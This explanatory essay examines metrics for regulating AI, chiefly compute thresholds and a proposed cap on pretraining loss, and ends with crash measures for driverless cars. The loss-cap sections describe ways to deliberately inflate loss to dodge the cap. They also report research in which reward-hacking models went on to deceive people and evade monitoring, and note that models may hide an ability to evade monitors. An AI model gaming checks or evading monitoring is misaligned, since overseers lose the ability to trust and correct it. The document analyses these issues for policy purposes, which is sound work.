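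If lawmakers instead want to cover the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise when leading developers use more compute and fall when they need less. The EU's definition fits this second aim, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones. The American laws set a fixed number and do not state which of the two aims it serves.

### Capability that the count leaves out

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and a larger total usually meant a more capable model. Periodic updates to the compute threshold could account for steady gains in efficiency. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, argues that updates will not be enough, because developers now improve models in several ways that have no stable relation to the number of operations counted.

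In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher", which can take much less compute than learning from raw text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Producing a student also takes compute to train the teacher and generate its outputs, but Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the student's own training. If a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and distils it into a student with 3 × 10²⁵, only the teacher is a frontier model under California law, though far more people may use the student.

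The company remains subject to SB 53 because it trained the teacher model. SB 53 would not cover a competitor that collected the teacher's answers through the company's public service and trained a student model on them. New York's original rule would have covered any sufficiently expensive student model, whoever made it, so removing that rule left a gap.

Developers also use one model to write training text for another. The EU counts the compute used for this, but the Biden order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, synthetic text accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Current rules leave out the separate models that some developers train to score answers during reinforcement learning.

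The laws do count compute used for reinforcement learning, but they give each operation the same weight as in pretraining, even though it can improve a model much more. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with additional training in reasoning. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on difficult mathematics problems. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the original compute, and using the same amount for more pretraining would barely have changed the scores. However, part of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering.

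Weighting pretraining and reinforcement learning compute equally can lead a law to cover the weaker of two models. Suppose one developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and a tenth as much for reinforcement learning, for a total of 8.8 × 10²⁵. Another uses 1.1 × 10²⁶ for pretraining alone. Only the second model exceeds California's threshold, although the first is probably better at reasoning.

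Reinforcement learning also makes total training compute harder to know in advance. A developer can keep training a finished model for months, adding to that total, and may cross a threshold long after the first release.

**Computation at the time of use.** Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and often do better with more time. Software around the model can help as much. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a Claude model access to files and programming tools, which makes it far better at programming without additional training. Two customers may therefore get very different capabilities from the same model, depending on what they spend and what they connect it to, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't measure that difference.

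A model trained on proteins or DNA may need far less compute than a chatbot to pose a biological risk. Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times that threshold but a hundredth of California's. None of the laws now in force includes the lower threshold for biological models. They also cover only general-purpose or foundation models, so a narrow biological model could remain outside them however much compute was used to train it.

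All this makes compute a poor measure of how capable a given model is. It could still be a good trigger if the most capable models kept coming from the largest training runs, which Epoch AI considered likely. A threshold would then miss many later models that matched them with less compute, but it would cover the first model to reach each new capability.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence against that assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high.

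*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said many of the models used far less than 10²⁶. According to McCandlish's replies, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a narrow definition of training does not explain the low figures.

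"Most" allows exceptions, and Anthropic did not say which models fell below the line. In the discussion under that forum post, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting the statement. If they did, the largest training runs may still produce the most capable models, and the smaller Claude models advanced the frontier only for a time or in some respects.

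Kaplan expects the link to weaken further. As AI speeds up research, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, even without deliberately slowing its work. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A threshold based on one model's training leaves out most of the experiments that made the model possible.

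The immediate effect on SB 53 is limited, because the law's main duties, such as the safety framework, fall on any company that has trained at least one frontier model and has enough revenue. One training run above 10²⁶ operations is enough to bring Anthropic under them. But a company must publish information about a new model on release only if that model is above the threshold. Anthropic could release a model below the threshold that advances the frontier without being required to report on it, though it may publish a report anyway. A company with an equally capable model and no run above 10²⁶ would have no duties under the law.

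Laws in New York and Illinois that use the same definition as California's are about to take effect. California must reassess its definition every year, but changing it would require the legislature to pass an amendment. The EU is better placed because its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times lower, and the Commission can designate capable models that fall below it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the company's models come close to that threshold.

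The disclosure also changes how to read forecasts of the number of regulated models. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center takes this as a sign that a rule for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶.

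These forecasts extrapolate from the compute of past models. Epoch AI, for example, uses historical trends in investment and in how closely developers cluster near the frontier. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of leading models, some models counted as above the threshold may fall below it, and the forecasts start too high. If developers can also reach the frontier with smaller training runs, fewer models will cross 10²⁶ than expected, while more models will be highly capable. The main worry about the American threshold would then be that it misses capable models, whereas critics had mostly expected it to cover too many.

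The numbers could still rise, because developers may use efficiency gains to do larger training runs, as they often have before. Kumar and Manning also consider a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would avoid covering hundreds of models, but it too would miss an advanced model that needed much less compute than the largest.

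### Earlier limits on computing power

The United States has tried to regulate by computing power before, and had to keep raising the threshold. In 1991, its export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By early 2001, exporters shipping to the most closely watched civilian destinations needed a licence only for machines above 85,000 MTOPS. The figure had risen more than 400-fold, doubling about once a year on average.

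The government raised the limit because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a personal computer that the government classed as a weapon. Congress slowed revisions by requiring 180 days' notice before a new limit for certain countries could take effect. Computers were improving so quickly that each new limit was partly out of date by the time it took effect.

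In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the unit of measurement. Buyers could by then match a supercomputer by connecting large numbers of ordinary processors, and the old formula did not distinguish well between these clusters and purpose-built machines. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives vector processors, the type found in specialised supercomputers, three times the weight of ordinary ones. The department has since had to raise the limit on this measure too.

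The supercomputer limit erred mostly by covering more and more harmless machines as hardware improved, and raising the limit fixed this for a while. A training compute threshold errs in both directions, because cheaper hardware pushes ordinary models above it while better algorithms let advanced models stay below it. Raising the threshold reduces the first error but makes the second worse. The 2006 change, which altered what the government counted, is therefore the closer precedent.

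Controls on AI chips show how a company can exploit the choice of what to measure. The export rule of October 2022 applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia escaped the rule by reducing the data speed of two of its products, leaving their processing performance largely intact. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data speed and added one on performance relative to chip size.

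An AI developer close to a training-compute threshold has similar options. It could shift computation from the training run that the law counts to a teacher model, or to the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this to avoid regulation, and the efficiency gains that Kaplan describes would happen without any law. But a developer can now stay below the threshold much more easily than lawmakers assumed when they chose it.

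### The dispute over a federal line

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, and in late 2026 the compute threshold became one of the main disagreements about such a law. In June, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. The framework adds that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

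In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but said some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

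Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarises his argument that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, so a 10²⁵ threshold would also cover models trained with a hundredth of that compute. He also argued that safety rules impose fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb more easily than small ones, so the law would give the large ones an advantage.

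Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer a large amount. On the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, such a run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. It would also be easier to hide than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because it would need 3,000 chips for three months instead of 30,000. A law that used only this threshold would cover many companies that are far from the frontier.

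But Anthropic's framework also has a financial test. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no obligations under the framework as long as its AI revenue stayed below $500 million and its research spending below $1 billion. The same applies to the independent developers Sacks mentions. If the bill keeps this test, the burden would fall on large companies with middling models. For example, a firm selling a popular coding assistant could pass $500 million in revenue and train a modest model of its own. It would then need an outside evaluator, a security programme and a risk report every six months. That is a substantial cost for a company whose product may pose no catastrophic risk, so Sacks's point about fixed costs is somewhat persuasive here. A right of rebuttal like the EU's would help such firms, but the framework does not include one.

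Anthropic's disclosure, published four days after Sacks's second objection, undermines the comparison with 10²⁷. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than ten times the proposed line. A federal threshold of 10²⁶ would have excluded those models from any duty that applies to individual models. It would also have excluded their developer altogether if the developer had trained nothing larger.

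Under-inclusion is the more serious error, because a model able to help with a biological attack or a major cyberattack could reach the public without an independent evaluation. Over-inclusion imposes paperwork and testing on large companies, which can recover some of the expense from customers. The lower threshold is therefore the better choice as long as the size test is in place. Without that test, Sacks's objection would be much stronger, because the expense would fall on the firms that can least afford it and are least likely to build the most dangerous models.

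A lower threshold would not stay adequate for long. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, cutting the threshold to a tenth makes up for 15 months of progress. If Congress set it at 10²⁵ in January 2027 and left it there, by spring 2028 the law would fail to cover models as capable as those it would have missed with a 10²⁶ threshold when it took effect.

How quickly officials can change the threshold therefore matters more than its initial value. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the October draft as rigid. The draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. It would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise this part because the wording was not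 precise enough. If the final bill kept the override and made the compute threshold equally hard to change, no state could cover the models that an outdated federal threshold missed.

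## The proposal to cap pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limiting AI development by pretraining loss instead of computing power. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text after the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

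*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the proposal's central passage. Developers would agree on the first in a series of limits, based on loss "and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

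The cap is an idea for a voluntary industry standard, not a law or a draft of one, and OpenAI employees soon added that they were not making a specific proposal. It drew detailed objections within two weeks, so the industry could examine the metric before anyone depended on it. European regulators, by contrast, learned how badly they had misjudged plug-in hybrids only after the cars were on the road.

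The cap would work as an unusual pass mark, because a company would comply by keeping its score bad enough. It would also give companies a stronger motive for gaming than the compute thresholds do, because a company that reached the cap would have to stop training better base models, while one that crosses a compute threshold has to publish documents and report incidents.

### How the score works

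A language model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. For each token that actually comes next, take the probability *p* that the model gave it, then average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

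If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in another, the two logarithms are −0.69 and −2.30, and the loss is 1.5. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the term in Pachocki's title, is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so you can calculate either number from the other.

OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities the models assigned to the correct tokens rose from about 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about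 50 per cent.

AI companies trust loss because it changes predictably as they scale up training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) reports Pachocki's view that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and easier to game. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks, while loss has remained informative.

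Loss has another advantage over training compute. A more efficient pretraining method can bring a model under a compute threshold, but the model's loss would be as low as before, so a loss cap would still apply.

Nobody knows how to predict from a loss figure which dangerous abilities a model will have, so companies choosing a cap would have to guess what it would prevent. Pachocki says he does not know which capabilities will appear between a loss of 0.70 and 0.68, and that developers may not be testing for them today. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

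### The acceleration in OpenAI's figures

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the 13 models on OpenAI's graph. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. A fit with two straight lines puts the change of pace in February 2026, after which loss fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

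The evidence for the change of pace comes from only a few models and a small set of test code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, but doubts that it is. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and the graph may not correct for this. The change could distort comparisons with GPT-4, but it came too early to explain a bend in 2026.

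Mowshowitz also points to a long flat stretch in the graph. GPT-5.2 was a far better model than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but had nearly the same loss. OpenAI had made most of its progress in that period through reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

### Comparing one company with another

A common limit requires scores that are comparable across companies. Today's scores are not, because each company measures loss on its own private code, and one codebase may be easier to predict than another. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

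Companies also split text into tokens differently, which makes their models' losses hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 900 for each. If one company splits the page into 1,000 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,200, its model has a loss of 0.75 and looks much closer to a cap of 0.70. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic first.

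Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens is an easy solution to the token problem. Differences in test text require a shared test, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a developer that trained on it would get a misleadingly low score. A low score would hurt the developer under a cap, but it would also make the comparison between models unreliable.

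### A cap that stops the weaker model

Kaplan replied to Pachocki in a post on 4 December. Kaplan's first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and the evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
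| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed on a cap of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken it and o3 would have passed, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Moving the cap would not have helped, because any limit that stopped o3 would also have stopped GPT-4o, the weakest of the four, unless it fell between 0.902 and 0.904, where it would still have let o1 through. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

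The capability score combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which uses public results. Anthropic adds internal benchmarks, so its scores do not match the public ones, and outsiders cannot reproduce them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an earlier Anthropic model, cites the company's estimate that the best scores used to rise by about 15.5 points a year. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 17 months of progress.

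Public tests also showed a large gap between GPT-4o and o1, for example on graduate-level science questions, so the evidence does not rest only on a competitor's index, which could be biased. A better defence of the cap than doubting the index is that loss indicates a model's potential. Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, which later training helps it to use. GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning, so a cautious rule could reasonably have stopped GPT-4.5. But the same rule would still have allowed o3, which was more capable at the time.

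These examples come from 2024 and 2025, when loss was almost flat. Loss may track capability better in 2026, now that pretraining is improving quickly again. But a cap would hold loss flat again while companies improved their models in other ways. The rise from 127 to 149 gives a rough idea of how much the models could improve under a cap.

### Making the score worse on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could raise a model's loss without weakening the model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes this as a way around the limit at almost no cost.

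Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a company that trains a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give the letter a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite.

A less obvious trick would be to blur the probabilities. The company could multiply the model's probability for each token by 0.9 and spread the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the whole vocabulary. The tokens would keep their ranking, so the model's first choice would not change, but its loss would rise by about 0.1, since −ln 0.9 is 0.105. At the recent rate of improvement, this would hide about eight months of progress, and the company could reverse it with a line of code.

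An auditor who read the training code would probably catch both tricks. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors should also inspect the training data and briefly train the model further to reveal any ability the company has hidden. They worry more about changes with an innocent explanation. A company might adopt a new way of splitting text into tokens, train its models to predict several tokens at once, or add data that happens to make the score worse. Each can be sensible engineering, so an auditor would have to decide whether the company also made the change to stay under the cap.

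In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls perplexity very easy to game, while Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible metrics would be easier. They could both be right, since a benchmark is even simpler to fail deliberately because the model only has to give wrong answers. The more important difference from car emissions is access. Researchers could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust without the company's help, but only the developer has the base model, the training code and the test text. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays on slowing down name no outside verifier, though Kaplan's post does discuss outside evaluators working inside the companies.

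### A push towards reinforcement learning

Companies under a loss cap would probably move researchers and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The economics of effort diversion predicts this because the cap would restrict one way of improving a model but not a close substitute. Kaplan's third objection is that reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path".

A model trained with reinforcement learning learns to do whatever earns a high score, whether or not its designers intended it, like the racing boat that circled for points. Developers build practice tasks, called environments, that are scored automatically, and a model can learn to exploit any flaw in the scoring. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

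*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, even in situations outside their training. A cap meant to give researchers time to improve monitoring could therefore encourage training that makes monitoring harder.

It is uncertain how much the cap would add to this risk. Companies already invest heavily in reinforcement learning because it works, and would continue to without a cap. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial. Pachocki's wording also allows for a second limit on capability after reinforcement learning, which would remove much of the incentive to switch to it. The objection is therefore strong against a limit on loss alone, but much weaker if the limit also covers later training.

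### The case for an incomplete limit

Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, accept most of these criticisms but still favour the idea. They think a simple version, in which companies stop training models with lower loss for at least the next few months, would be good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though worse than other ways of slowing down.

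They argue that a limit that leaves out reinforcement learning is incomplete, but harmful only if it displaces better rules. They expect it to lead to better rules instead, because a first standard would give companies something to amend and extend. Auditors would probably notice blatant gaming, and the companies could then rewrite the definition. The history of car testing partly supports this. The EU replaced its laboratory cycle and added a road test, but only after many years of misleading results. Loss limits would need to be revised much faster if models keep improving at their 2026 pace.

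Larsen and colleagues worry that researchers could keep discovering better training methods while the cap prevented companies from using them in a full-sized model, a problem that auditing cannot fix. When the cap ended, or if one company broke it, the next model could use all of those improvements at once. A thief or a foreign rival could also steal the methods and use them without any cap.

Suppose a cap freezes progress for 12 months, and a company then needs only three more months to catch up to where it would have been without the cap. An ability that would have appeared in month 6 arrives in month 13, about seven months late, while one due in month 15 arrives on time. During the catch-up, the company makes 15 months of progress in three, so everyone else has to adapt five times as fast. In practice, the backlog of improvements would be smaller, because some are discovered only in full-sized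 training runs.

Larsen and colleagues reply that a cap is harmful overall only if the sudden jump does more harm than the earlier delay did good. Companies could also lift the limit gradually. This reply is persuasive for a cap of a few months, when the backlog is small and safety researchers badly need the time. It is less persuasive for a long cap, because the backlog keeps growing and companies have more time to shift into reinforcement learning. Pachocki's cap would last until researchers reached a milestone, and nobody knows how long that would take. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

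Larsen and colleagues would like the cap much better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. Another option is to limit the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate this with a company that cuts this share of its computing power from 66 to 20 per cent and uses much of the rest to serve customers. Because experiments need computing power, the limit would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. A company could evade it by labelling capability research as safety work or running it on unreported computers. Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

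### What Kaplan would measure as well

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, and does not reject loss as a measure. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to track three quantities alongside loss.

One alternative to pretraining loss is a model's overall capability after all its training. This measure would correct the ranking of GPT-4.5 and o3, because benchmarks would pick up the effects of reinforcement learning. But benchmarks have the weaknesses that led Pachocki to prefer loss, and a company could measure final capability only after training the model. Loss is available earlier and can be forecast, so the two measures would be useful at different times.

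Another is a model's ability to evade monitoring, which is closest to the cap's purpose of keeping models from outgrowing the methods people use to watch them. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hide their actions. But Pachocki expects future models to recognise more often that someone is testing them, so a low score on an evasion test could mean either that the model cannot evade monitoring or that it has concealed the ability.

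Kaplan would also measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries about systems that improve their successors without human oversight, and loss does not show how much AI research such systems already do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how much the result depends on the method of measurement. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI multiplied their output by about four, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

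Anthropic says the figure for code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. The company does not reward employees for the number of lines they write, so they have had little reason to inflate the count. A limit based on lines of code would give the company a reason to reduce the count without slowing research, for example by having its AI systems write more compact programs.

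## Crash rates and disengagement counts for driverless cars

For about a decade, one of the most quoted safety figures for driverless cars was the number of "disengagements", occasions when the technology failed or the test driver took over. The cars' makers counted these themselves. California required companies testing the cars on public roads with a person at the wheel to report each one. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports every year from 2016, then abolished the requirement in April 2026.

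### Why takeovers were a poor measure

The press ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement, and those near the top advertised their position. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles, up from about 206 a year earlier, ahead of Google's sister company Waymo with 13,219. But Baidu had only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles of driving in California that year, while Waymo drove 1.45 million miles there. With so few events, Baidu's true figure could have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles, so the ranking did not show which company had the better rate.

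The count also depended on where a company tested. Suppose a system disengages once every 5,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 500 miles in a city centre. A company that does 90% of its testing in the suburbs will report about 2,600 miles per disengagement, while a company with the same software that does 90% in the centre will report about 550.

Companies also interpreted the rule differently. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, replayed takeovers in a simulator to decide which had mattered for safety. Cautious test drivers take over earlier than relaxed ones, so a company that told its drivers to be careful made its own score worse. The easiest way to improve the score was to have drivers wait longer before taking over, which would have made testing more dangerous. California set no target for disengagements, so the pressure to reduce them came entirely from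 publicity.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules says manufacturers opposed expanding the reports, arguing that many disengagements happen for routine reasons. The department agreed. Companies that test with a driver must now report only takeovers in response to a system failure. The department's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the current text, defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. These companies must report every such takeover, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened next. Companies that test without a driver must report each time a car gets stuck in the road.

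The new count is a closer proxy for safety, but the company still decides whether a malfunction prompted the takeover. If a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a cyclist, the company could attribute the takeover to a system failure or to an overcautious driver. The definition includes degraded performance, which should settle many such cases, and the DMV can demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before the event.

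Companies must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The DMV narrowed its original definition because sudden braking is often the right response to danger. Even so, a company that wanted fewer reports could make its cars brake slightly more gently, even when hard braking would be safer.

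### How far a fleet must drive to prove itself

Regulators tolerate such measures because deaths are too rare to show how safe a company's cars are before they enter service. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers.

If *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is *R*^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence, the fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have at most a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Writing *C* for the level of confidence, this gives

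*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If there were one death, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 400 years.

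Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same formula gives only 3.9 million miles for them. Injury crashes are therefore a useful early proxy for deaths, as well as a harm in themselves. The proxy could still mislead if a driverless car prevented many minor injuries but had a rare fault that killed people.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on an engineering mailing list, one researcher objects that RAND's approach considers only a car's mileage. Companies take many precautions before they put a car on the road, so the researcher would judge the driving by how much it adds to the confidence they already have. This describes how engineers work more fairly, but outsiders have to trust the evidence from before the car was on the road. RAND's formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, whereas companies keep changing their software and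 moving into new cities.

California requires far fewer miles than RAND's distances. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. At the human rate, 50,000 miles would produce about 0.04 reported injuries on average. That is too few for the requirement to show that a car is safer than a human driver, though it can expose an immature system.

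### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for injury crashes to be very informative. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its figures imply about 183 crashes in which somebody was hurt, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. They also imply about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 for human drivers.

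Waymo's mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumed a fleet with no deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, so any comparison based on deaths alone would still be very uncertain.

The result depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the counties where it operates, then keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it uses, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the benchmark includes both vehicles' mileage. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense areas.

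Finally, Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Crashes in which an airbag went off are a useful check because Waymo does not adjust the human rate for them, and its own rate is still 82 per cent lower.

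Waymo wrote this analysis itself, using methods its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals. The crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires every operator to file. Waymo publishes its mileage and the list of crashes it counted, so others can repeat the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read through the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. They then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent qualified, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent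 below the human rate for all such crashes and 81 per cent below it for those with injuries.

Insurance claims are another source of data, and they do not depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The cars led to 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving the latest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

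| Analysis | Miles without a driver | Outcome | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | −82% |
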